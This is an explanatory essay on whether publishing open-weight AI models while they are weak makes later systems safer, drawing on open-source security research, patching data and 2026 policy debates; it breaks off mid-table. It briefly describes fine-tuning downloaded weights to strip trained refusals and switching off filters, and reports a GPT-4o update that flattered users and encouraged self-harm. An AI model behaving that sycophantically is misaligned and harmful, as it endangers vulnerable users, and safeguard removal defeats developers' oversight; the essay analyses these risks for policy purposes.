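# Does releasing open-weight AI models while the stakes are low make later AI systems safer?

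## The argument for releasing weights while models are weak

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A large language model has billions of them; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, runs a long series of calculations on them using the weights, and converts the result back into text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can therefore run the model without going through the company that trained it.

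Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta has done with Llama, the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1, and OpenAI with gpt-oss. These are called open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer access only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Anthropic's Claude is one of these closed models. People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower term because most developers who publish weights don't publish their training data and code.

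One argument for publishing weights is that developers should do it now, while models are too weak to do great harm. Outsiders could then find the models' flaws, and developers could build the fixes into the more dangerous systems that come later.

### What a download permits

A researcher can send text to a model through an interface and read its response. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on a smaller set of data), but only on the company's machines and under its rules.

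Researchers who download a model's weights can study it without going through the company that made it. They can record the calculations inside the model as it runs, which provides data for interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their answers. They can fine-tune the model on any data they like, including data chosen to remove its trained refusals, which shows what the model could do for anyone else who removed them. They can also work in private, on their own hardware, with a version that no company will change halfway through an experiment.

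These benefits require the developer to give up control of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes what the developer loses. Companies protect closed models with safeguards such as filters that catch dangerous requests, usage monitoring, and account bans. A user who has the weights can switch the filters off, and the developer cannot see who is running the model or for what. Refusals trained into the weights last somewhat longer, but Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning will undo them in any model.

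Developers also cannot take back an open-weight model once they have released it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A hosting site can delete its own copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but a determined user will find the file elsewhere. A fix to a closed model also reaches every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

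The benefits and harms of releasing a model's weights both come from letting anyone modify the model. Safety researchers and would-be attackers both want to remove a model's refusals, and access to the weights lets either group do so.

### Five claims

The case for early release is easier to judge as a chain of separate claims:

1. Release lets more people find flaws.
2. The flaws they find lead to fixes.
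3. The fixes carry over to later, stronger systems.
4. The harm that released models do in the meantime is small.
5. No cheaper route gives the same knowledge.

The argument needs all five conditions to hold. If outsiders find nothing that the developer's own staff had missed, nobody has learned anything from publication. If they find many flaws but nobody fixes them, the main readers of their findings may be attackers. If the fixes work only on the current model, the next generation will be as unsafe as it would have been anyway. Large harm in the meantime could outweigh even real lessons. And if developers could learn the same things by giving trusted researchers private access to the weights, the lessons would be a reason to do that rather than to publish.

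An argument that needs five claims to hold is weaker than it looks. A reader who thinks each claim is 80% likely and independent of the others should give the whole argument only a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). This calculation is too crude to settle the question, because the claims can be partly true and are not fully independent, but it shows that finding each step plausible is not enough to accept the conclusion. Even if one claim fails, releasing weights could still be right, because open weights also lower prices, widen access and let a hospital keep its data on site, whether or not they make future systems safer.

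Even sources sympathetic to this argument qualify parts of it. Bengio and colleagues write that a wider pool of researchers makes it more likely that someone will identify a harmful flaw, but that this is "not guaranteed". Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, concedes that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models.

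The claim about harm usually rests on a release's marginal effect, meaning the damage it makes possible beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an example. Because OpenAI could not recall the weights after release, it first fine-tuned its own model for biological and chemical work and for hacking, as an attacker might. Even these versions stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" capability. It then ran its biology tests on other companies' open models and found that, on most of these tests, at least one model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to add much to what open models could already do in biology. This reasoning is sound for a single release but can fail when developers repeat it. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases,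 each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to a large one.

The fourth claim also limits how long the argument applies. Once a released model could do great and lasting harm, the stakes are no longer low, and the argument fails even if the other claims hold. Greenblatt, who weighs an estimate of deaths from bioterrorism against the value of the research, expects release to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or can copy themselves and survive without human help. A forum post, *Thoughts on open source AI*, proposes a rule for the transition based on coordinated disclosure in computer security, where the finder of a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Evaluators would first work out what new harms a model makes possible, and its developer could publish the weights only after society had put defences in place. The rule would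 allow the release of weak models immediately and permanently block any model whose dangers had no remedy.

This argument holds only while models are weak, but weights released because of it can't be withdrawn later. A developer who relies on it therefore needs to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop releasing weights. That decision needs to come early, because Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

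### The older idea of iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching how people use it, improving the safety measures, and repeating the process with a stronger system. This way of learning from a system while it is still weak did not begin as an argument for publishing weights. The fullest early account, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), covers two years of selling access to GPT-3 through an API. The company had expected political disinformation to be the main abuse, and had capped the length of the model's output to make long fake articles harder to produce. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. Meanwhile, OpenAI caught and stopped hundreds of people misusing the model, some in ways it had not foreseen or had thought would be rare, such as spam for dubious medical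 products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI stated the general principle a year later in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wanted to deploy less powerful versions first, with "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", so that nobody would have only one chance to get things right. A gradual transition would also let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The company expected the balance of benefits and dangers to shift at some point, and said it would then change its plans. In 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", but it cautioned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive"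 for future ones.

All or nearly all of this concerned closed products. OpenAI mentioned open-sourcing in passing in 2023 as one way to spread the use of AI, but a footnote to the 2022 account describes its lessons as most relevant to others who deploy models through an API. OpenAI learned about the spam and the role-play by watching its customers, and it could respond by cutting them off. A developer that publishes weights can't monitor or cut off people who run the model themselves, so it has to rely on what outsiders choose to study and report. Their findings may be richer in some respects, since they can look inside the model, but they tell the developer very little about how people misuse it. OpenAI's experience therefore supports learning from weak systems in general, but it is poor evidence for doing so by releasing their weights.

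In one early case involving weights, OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then published it later. Its 2025 post attributed that caution to its older belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* (2025) reports his view that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment.

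EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, applied the idea directly to weights. It was building an open model similar to GPT-3 and gave its reasons in *Why release a large language model*, which makes most of the five claims. It argued that researchers with little money could study the model, and that interpretability work in particular needs the weights. The lessons might carry over, because the first AI system to transform society could be a scaled-up version of the same design. It considered the danger small because no catastrophe had followed GPT-3, and the GPT-3 paper had already shown well-funded groups how to build their own. Release therefore offered a chance to do "safety critical research before such models become truly dangerous". But the group said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it was capable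 of. The post is weakest on the second link, because it explains why outsiders would learn things but not who would turn the findings into repairs, or why the companies building the strongest systems would adopt them.

### The exchange of July 2026

The argument reached national politics in the summer of 2026. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter urging policymakers to promote open weights instead. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

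Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about competition, cost and national advantage, with a short passage on safety. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that open models let many teams find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Their evidence is an analogy with open-source software, which they say showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". A 2023 letter signed by more than 1,800 people had already called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025).

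Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered on 27 July. He opposed a ban and agreed with much of the letter, but disagreed that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely". He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy even when all goes well. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with the results used to judge how much risk open ones add.

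The two positions are closer than the headlines implied. The signatories wrote that safety "may depend" on openness, a weaker claim than the "necessarily" that Amodei rejected. He also called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", valuable to researchers and others, so he accepted much of what the case for releasing weak models early rests on. His biology example is about harm from strong models and doesn't address whether studying weak ones produces fixes that last. The signatories didn't address that question either.

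Both sides had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that Replit, another signatory, builds its products on other companies' models and gains when those get cheaper. She suggests OpenAI may have feared that the government would decide which models companies can offer. Anthropic makes its money from closed models, and Amodei acknowledged the accusation that it wanted a ban to protect its business. But commercial interest does not predict very well which side a company took. As Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out, Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, and both signed.

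## Whether open source code leads to more flaws being found

The companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights took their main safety evidence from open-source software, programs whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Programmers have published code this way for decades, and public databases list the vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) found in it. Open-source software is therefore the longest-running test of the first claim, that release lets more people find flaws.

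Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about the volunteers behind the Linux operating system, gave the best-known version of the claim: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that a flaw the code's author can't see will be obvious to somebody else, and publishing the code gives that person the chance to look. Programmers call this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Sceptics reply that most people who could read the code never do.

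*On the security of open source software* (Payne, 2002) gives examples for both sides. In 1992, programmers at Borland built a secret login into InterBase, the company's database software. It was found nine years later, shortly after the source code became public. But flaws in Mailman, a program for running mailing lists, went unnoticed for three years, and flaws in MIT's login system Kerberos for more than ten, although anyone could read the code of both. InterBase is the more informative case, because the same program went from closed to open and the discovery followed. However, people remember it because it turned out well, and it can't show how often opening a program has that effect.

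### Why openness might make no difference to security

Attackers can read published code too. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, concluded that if openness speeds up attackers and defenders equally, an open program would in the long run be exactly as hard to break as a closed one.

His argument starts from a model of how software improves with testing. Testers run a program for t hours and fix every flaw they find, finding the common ones first. A flaw that causes a failure every ten minutes will be gone by the end of the first day. One that causes a failure every thousand years will probably remain after testing, but it will hardly ever matter. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws in between, which cause a failure about once every t hours.

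Anderson shows that a large, well-tested program has roughly as many flaws at each level of rarity: about as many that show up once in 100 to 1,000 hours as once in 1,000 to 10,000. In symbols, the number of flaws with failure rate ε is proportional to K/ε, where K is a constant that is larger for worse code. Each of these flaws has a chance of e^(−εt) of surviving t hours of testing. Adding up the failures that the survivors cause gives the failure rate of the whole program:

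∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

Doubling the testing time t therefore halves the failure rate K/t. If a failure means someone breaks in, K/t is also the rate at which an attacker succeeds.

Now suppose that the developer hides the source code, and that this makes flaws λ times slower to find.

1. The testers' t hours now achieve only as much as t/λ hours did before.
2. An attacker who could somehow read the code would succeed at the rate K/(t/λ), or λK/t, which is λ times the old rate.
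3. The attacker can't read the code either, and so works λ times more slowly. The success rate is K/(t/λ) × 1/λ = K/t, the same as for the open program.

With 10,000 hours of testing, a K of 1 and a λ of 4 (Anderson cites a range of 3 to 5 for mature software), an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to break the open program. The same testing of the closed program is equivalent to only 2,500 hours, so an attacker with the source code would need about 2,500 hours to break it. An attacker without the source code needs four times as long, which is also about 10,000 hours.

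This result is about how secure the program is, but the argument for early release depends on how many flaws people find. In the model, they find more when the program is open. If testers find flaws at a rate of K/t, the total found grows with K × ln t for an open program and with K × ln(t/λ) for a closed one. The open program's testers are therefore ahead by K × ln λ flaws. They gain this lead early, and it then stays constant. Anderson describes the same effect as a burden on the vendor, whose staff would have to fix many more bugs if outside testers had the source code.

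A closed developer can do better than a tie if its staff test with the source code and attackers don't have it, which lowers the attacker's success rate to K/(λt). Anderson expected this advantage to disappear quickly for large commercial products, because tens of thousands of outside testers would soon outnumber a few dozen employees.

### What breaks the tie

The tie between open and closed code depends on four assumptions: a program has many flaws, the flaws are independent of one another, testers find them at random, and developers fix them immediately. Anderson didn't think real software met these conditions. He wanted the theorem to draw attention to how real software departs from them, since any advantage for open or closed code has to come from those departures.

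Some departures favour openness. Testers don't search at random, because each has particular skills and habits. After one person has tested a program until it seems reliable, a second person will quickly find several new bugs. This is probably the best theoretical support for Raymond, since it means a hundred readers will find more bugs than one reader who spends a hundred times as long. Programmers may also write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their work, which would give open code a lower K from the start.

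Others favour the attacker. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, so nobody may look closely at a dull component such as the software that runs a smartcard reader, while a hostile government can put a whole team on it. Attackers also need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who put in a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is one in a thousand. Defenders can therefore find many flaws without making the program much harder to break.

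Finding one flaw can also lead people to find many related ones. For about 20 years, few people outside the payments industry paid attention to the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs, although some of the manuals were online. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the processors lost most of their value as a defence. The number of people who thought the design worth attacking had grown much more than access to it.

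Theory can't determine which of these effects is largest. Anderson suggested studying a program that had split into an open version and a closed one, which would come close to a controlled experiment. Researchers have instead compared different programs, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

### What counts of published flaws can show

Schryen (2009), in *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software*, compared 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed. He developed the analysis further in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011). He chose packages that did similar jobs, such as two web browsers and two email programs, and took their vulnerabilities from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. For each package he divided the number of days since its release by the number of vulnerabilities published in that time. A low figure means that new vulnerabilities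 appeared often. The 2011 article gives these averages:

| Type of software | Closed packages (days between published flaws) | Open packages (days between published flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Internet Explorer 7: 13.3 | Firefox 2: 5.2 |
| Email | Outlook Express 6: 120.7 | Thunderbird 1: 13.8 |
| Web server | IIS 5: 40.9 | Apache 2: 40.6 |
| Office | Microsoft Office 2003: 19.2 | OpenOffice 2: 63.2 |
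| Operating system | Windows 2000: 9.4; Windows XP: 9.0; Mac OS X: 4.6 | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4: 5.5; Debian 3.1: 6.5 |
| Database | Oracle 10g: 29.8; DB2 v8: 136.4 | MySQL 5: 46.0; PostgreSQL 8: 59.0 |

People published flaws in Thunderbird, which is open source, almost nine times as often as in Outlook Express, which is closed. But they published flaws in Microsoft Office, which is closed, three times as often as in the open-source OpenOffice. The rates for the two web servers were nearly identical. In 2009, Schryen had summarized his results as showing that the time between published flaws was shorter for open-source software in half of the cases and no different in the others. The office packages in the later table don't fit that summary.

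Even a consistent pattern would have been ambiguous, because the number of published flaws depends on how many the code contains, how hard people look for them, and how many of their discoveries become public. Schryen counted 167 flaws in Firefox and 74 in Internet Explorer. The extra 93 could be flaws that volunteers caught while similar ones stayed in Internet Explorer, as believers in many eyes would expect, or they could be evidence that Firefox was worse software. Some of the difference might also come from disclosure, since the security vendors Anderson had dealt with preferred to keep quiet about their bugs. Schryen warned against using the averages to rank packages, because they don't account for a program's size or how attractive it is to attackers.

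He also compared the severity of the flaws, which the database rates on a ten-point scale. The typical open package had a median severity of 5.7, and the typical closed one 6.8. About 30% of flaws in the typical open package were highly severe, compared with 46% in the typical closed one. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and 0.06), but with only 17 packages the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

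Altinkemer, Rees and Sridhar (2006), in *Vulnerabilities and Risk Management of Open Source Software*, found an even closer match among operating systems in the early 2000s. A new vulnerability turned up every 4.64 days in the open systems and every 4.82 days in the closed ones. They had to estimate many of the discovery dates, so the closeness of the match may be partly luck. By the market-share figures they cite, open systems ran on less than 3% of client computers. If people found flaws mainly through ordinary use, they should have found far more in the closed systems.

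Anderson noticed the same thing. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, yet each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year. With that much more testing from its users, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. He inferred that Linux had made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, and only more effective testing would support Raymond's claim.

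Some evidence suggests that these counts measure attention more than quality. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities in open and closed software and concluded that factors outside the software influenced the rate of discovery much more than its quality did. A high count for an open program is therefore more likely to mean that many people were looking for flaws than that the code was bad. Openness may not be why they were looking, since popular closed programs attract attention too.

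### How long flaws survive in public code

Another way to test Linus's law is to measure how long flaws last. If many people are reading a program and finding its flaws, they should find most of them quickly, and old code should gradually run out of flaws.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that old code ever runs out of flaws. He could not rule out from his data that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, which would mean that each discovery hardly reduces the number left. Schryen's figures are consistent with this for 12 of his 17 packages, both open and closed source, in which the total number of published flaws rose roughly in a straight line.

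Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested Rescorla's conclusion on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long put security first. They chose it because if even OpenBSD wasn't running out of flaws, less careful projects presumably weren't either. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then searched earlier versions to find when each one first appeared. Of these, 87 (62%) had been in the code since the first version they studied.

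Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. According to a statistical model, people had found about 68% of them by the end. OpenBSD's old code therefore seems to have become safer, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people reported took more than 2.6 years to surface, and any still undiscovered would raise that figure. Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how many people were searching, so reports may have fallen because fewer people were looking rather than because fewer flaws were left.

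*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 2020 and added Firefox. It examined 263 vulnerabilities from OpenBSD and 1,630 from Firefox, and found that both programs had become safer overall, but that new code was not reliably better than older code had been when it was new. The median flaw lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox. These figures are much shorter than Ozment and Schechter's 2.6 years, partly because the two studies dated flaws differently. When a flaw involved code from several releases, Shi and colleagues counted from the latest one, whereas Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest possible date when in doubt. Even with the later starting date, one in ten of OpenBSD's flaws lasted longer than seven years.

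Anyone can read the code of either program, so openness can't explain why people found flaws sooner in Firefox. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's larger developer community, test releases and bug-tracking system explain the difference. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also pays outsiders who report security flaws.

Flaw lifetimes vary just as widely across other open projects. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured them in 11 projects. Flaws remained for an average of four years before someone found and fixed them, according to a summary by the researchers' university, TU Darmstadt (*Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*). The average was about two years in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt internet traffic. In another study, *The Secret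 Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the 3,663 flaws examined stayed in the code for more than a year.

Taken literally, then, Raymond's law is false, since a great many bugs in public code go unfound for years. But these studies can't show that closed software does any better, because researchers date a flaw by going through every past version of the code, and closed vendors don't publish those. Flaws in closed code can last a long time too. The InterBase login lasted nine years, until the code became public.

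### Who does the reading

Having more contributors doesn't necessarily make code safer. Meneely and Williams (2009) examined the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files with fewer contributors. This doesn't show that the extra developers caused the flaws, because many people work on the largest and most important files, which have more room for mistakes and are searched more. But it does show a problem with counting contributors as the people Raymond's argument relies on to read code and notice flaws, since anyone who changes a file can also add a flaw to it.

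Those readers also need the right knowledge. Payne gives the example of a flaw in SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, that nobody could have found without understanding both the protocol and how attackers break encryption. He also scored three operating systems on their security features and known vulnerabilities. OpenBSD scored 10.2, Debian Linux −1.0 and Sun's closed system Solaris −3.5. The gap between the two open systems was more than four times the gap between Debian and Solaris. Payne thought this was mainly because OpenBSD's developers searched their own code for security problems before anyone had reported them. His scoring involved a good deal of judgement and covered only three systems, but like the difference between Firefox and OpenBSD, it suggests that what people do with open code matters more than whether it is open.

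Serious flaws in public code can go unnoticed when nobody reviews it. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a mistake in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. A large share of the world's websites used the library, and the faulty code had been public for about two years. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* quotes Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, as saying that in such cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking". The foundation responded with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which raised money for neglected projects that much of the internet relied on. Schneier (2020) argues in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* that publishing code makes it available for evaluation, but doesn't mean that anyone has evaluated it.

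The xz case of 2024 involved deliberate sabotage. Because xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, was open to volunteers, someone using the name Jia Tan was able to contribute for more than two years and earn enough trust to publish new releases. Two of these contained a backdoor that could have given the attacker access to servers around the world. The attacker disguised part of it as test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged download, where people reading the public code repository wouldn't see it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, wasn't reviewing xz when he discovered the backdoor. He was investigating why logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should have. Openness helped him too, because he could examine the software to find the cause of the delay, which would have been much harder with a closed program.

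On balance, the evidence supports the claim that opening a program's code lets outsiders find flaws its developers missed, and they are likely to find more when people with the right skills have a reason to look, such as a bounty, an organised audit, or a newly published kind of attack to try out. Without such a reason, serious flaws can remain in public code for years. How much openness adds by itself is still unknown, because researchers have mostly compared different programs, which differ in other ways too. These studies also predate AI systems that can search code cheaply and so make skilled review less scarce. A developer who publishes something to learn about its flaws therefore needs to consider who will look for them, and who will pay for the work that volunteers find dull.

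## Whether flaws found in open software get fixed

Finding a flaw improves safety only after someone fixes the software and the people who run it install the fix. Until then, the discovery can help attackers if a report of the flaw leaks. The case for early release therefore needs separate evidence for its second claim, that discovered flaws lead to fixes. Open-source software provides decades of evidence on whether they do.

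### From a report to an installed patch

Fixing a flaw in an open-source program usually takes several people. A researcher reports it to the program's maintainers, who decide what goes into the official version. They reproduce the problem, write a patch (a change that removes the flaw) and add it to the public code. Days or weeks later they release a new version that includes it. If companies have built the program into their own products, each has to add the patch and release an update too. Users then have to install the new version or the update.

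Attackers have several chances to exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The first comes when the flaw is reported, because people often discuss bugs in public before anyone has dealt with them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who study how open-source projects disclose vulnerabilities, cite earlier work which found that for over 21% of entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws, public discussion started before a patch was out.

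The patch itself is the next opportunity. Many open-source projects show every change to their code immediately, and a security patch reveals which lines were wrong. An attacker who watches the code can work backwards from the patch to the flaw, then use the flaw against everyone who is still waiting for the new version. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, could measure this wait for web browsers because their code is public. Schoen (2022) gives the averages for flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021:

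| Browser | Flaws | Days from report to public patch | Days from public patch to release | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 29.9 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 37.8 |
| WebKit (the basis of Apple's Safari) | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

Programmers wrote these patches quickly. Across all three browsers, about four-fifths of the delay came after the patch was public. WebKit's two-month delay was the most worrying because Apple required every iPhone browser to use WebKit.

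Mozilla holds Firefox security patches back from the public code until nearer the release, to give attackers less time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Projects could instead publish a patch at once and hide that it concerns security, but this probably wouldn't work for long, since attackers can train software to pick out security patches by other traits. Holding patches back makes a project less open, because outsiders can't check the patches until they are published. Closed vendors don't reveal patches before the release, although attackers can then compare the old version with the new one.

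A further delay arises when one company's product contains another's code, because the product's maker has to add the supplier's patch. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, says the team had found this delay especially long in recent work on chips and the software that controls them. He writes that a flaw is fixed for a device's owner only when they "download the update and install it". In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the company and product about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists, for instance, a macOS flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

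Installing the patch can be the slowest step. Companies supposedly install patches within 30 to 90 days, yet Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) found that halfway through 2026, 46% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack dated from 2025 or earlier. Some of these will have been only a few months beyond the normal patching cycle, but attackers wouldn't keep using old flaws if everyone had installed the patches. The number of patches is part of the problem. By Cisco Talos' count, a company that treated every flaw with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10 as urgent would have about 3,700 to patch, though 95% of them have less than a 5% estimated chance of being attacked.

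### Whether openness makes patches faster

Vendors release patches faster once a flaw is made public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that publishing a flaw makes the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing its patch on any given day would take 100 days on average. Raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average to 40 days.

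Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors released patches more quickly than closed ones. Only this second result bears on the value of publishing code, because the first is about publishing flaws, which outsiders can do as easily for a closed vendor's software as for an open one's.

Other evidence for the second result is mixed. Schryen also collected the patches for his 17 packages and found no significant difference between open and closed vendors' patching, though the small sample limits this result too. Project Zero's figures appear more favourable to openness. Between 2019 and 2021 the team reported 376 flaws under its standard terms, which give a vendor 90 days to release a patch, plus 14 more if the patch is nearly ready. Vendors had fixed 93% of them by the time Schoen published the results. Linux developers took 25 days on average, Google 44, Mozilla 46, Apple 69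 and Microsoft 83. Oracle took 109, though on only seven flaws.

A company's release schedule seems to affect how quickly it ships patches more than whether it publishes its code. Linux and Firefox, which are open, were patched faster than Windows, which is closed, but Apple took about as long to ship patches for WebKit, which is open, as it did for its products in general. Apple averaged 70 days for its mostly closed iPhone system, while Samsung and Google each averaged 72 for their phones running Android, which is largely open source. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's average is long partly because it releases patches once a month, and that Chrome is patched quickly partly because it has frequent releases.

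These averages probably make vendors look faster than they usually are. Schoen warns that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's, because they trust its reports and know it will publish the details if they miss the deadline. The samples are also small and depend on what individual researchers chose to look at. Still, the average time to fix a bug fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, and vendors missed the extended deadline only once in the last year of that period. Schoen thinks the spread of disclosure deadlines may be one reason.

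### Whether attackers gain more from the openness

Publishing a flaw to hurry the vendor also informs attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* associates full publication of a flaw's details with attacks that start sooner and spread more widely than attacks on flaws that researchers disclosed in a more limited way. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, because the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw before attackers know what to look for.

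Open code could give attackers a similar advantage even when nobody publishes the details. Sam Ransbotham, then at Boston College, looked for this advantage in 400 million alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 companies over two years. He matched the alerts to entries in the US government's vulnerability database and classified each affected product as open or closed. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, attackers tried to exploit flaws in open-source software about three days sooner than flaws in closed software, and the attempts spread about 50% further.

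Ransbotham also found more attacks on a flaw once a signature for it was available. A signature is a pattern that lets a detection system recognise an attack. He suggested that attackers were studying the signatures to learn how the attack worked. Attackers can learn from public patches in a similar way.

Dave Aitel, founder of the security company Immunity, rejected the conclusion about open source within days. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010), he argued that a single widely attacked bug in WordPress, the open-source program behind many websites, could skew the comparison. He also pointed out that Microsoft releases many patches together. An attacker who wants to break into unpatched Windows machines needs only one of the flaws they fix, so the others may never show up in the alerts. Open-source projects release patches one at a time, which gives attackers a reason to use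 each flaw. Intrusion detection data also leaves out attacks that the systems don't recognise.

Aitel offered no analysis, but recent data makes his point about WordPress look reasonable. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, identified 495 vulnerabilities as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that a third were in content management systems, the programs for running websites, and that many of those were in WordPress plugins. A comparison of open and closed software could therefore end up comparing WordPress with everything else.

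Ransbotham's result is also about attempted attacks, which a company can ignore if it has installed the patch. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told LinuxInsider that users of open software can write a patch themselves, while users of closed software have to wait for the vendor. Few users have the skill to write one.

### Project Glasswing

Until recently, the time it took to find flaws limited how many maintainers had to fix. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which removed much of that limit for about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. It gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it thought nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

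Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on the first results, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the severe ones. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) were real, but judged only 1,094 (62%) to be as serious as the model had estimated. One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, so that a fake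 bank site would look genuine. The maintainers have patched it.

They were among the minority. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. It had confirmed another 827 and hadn't yet reported them. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives the position on 2 November for flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Number of findings |
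|---|---|
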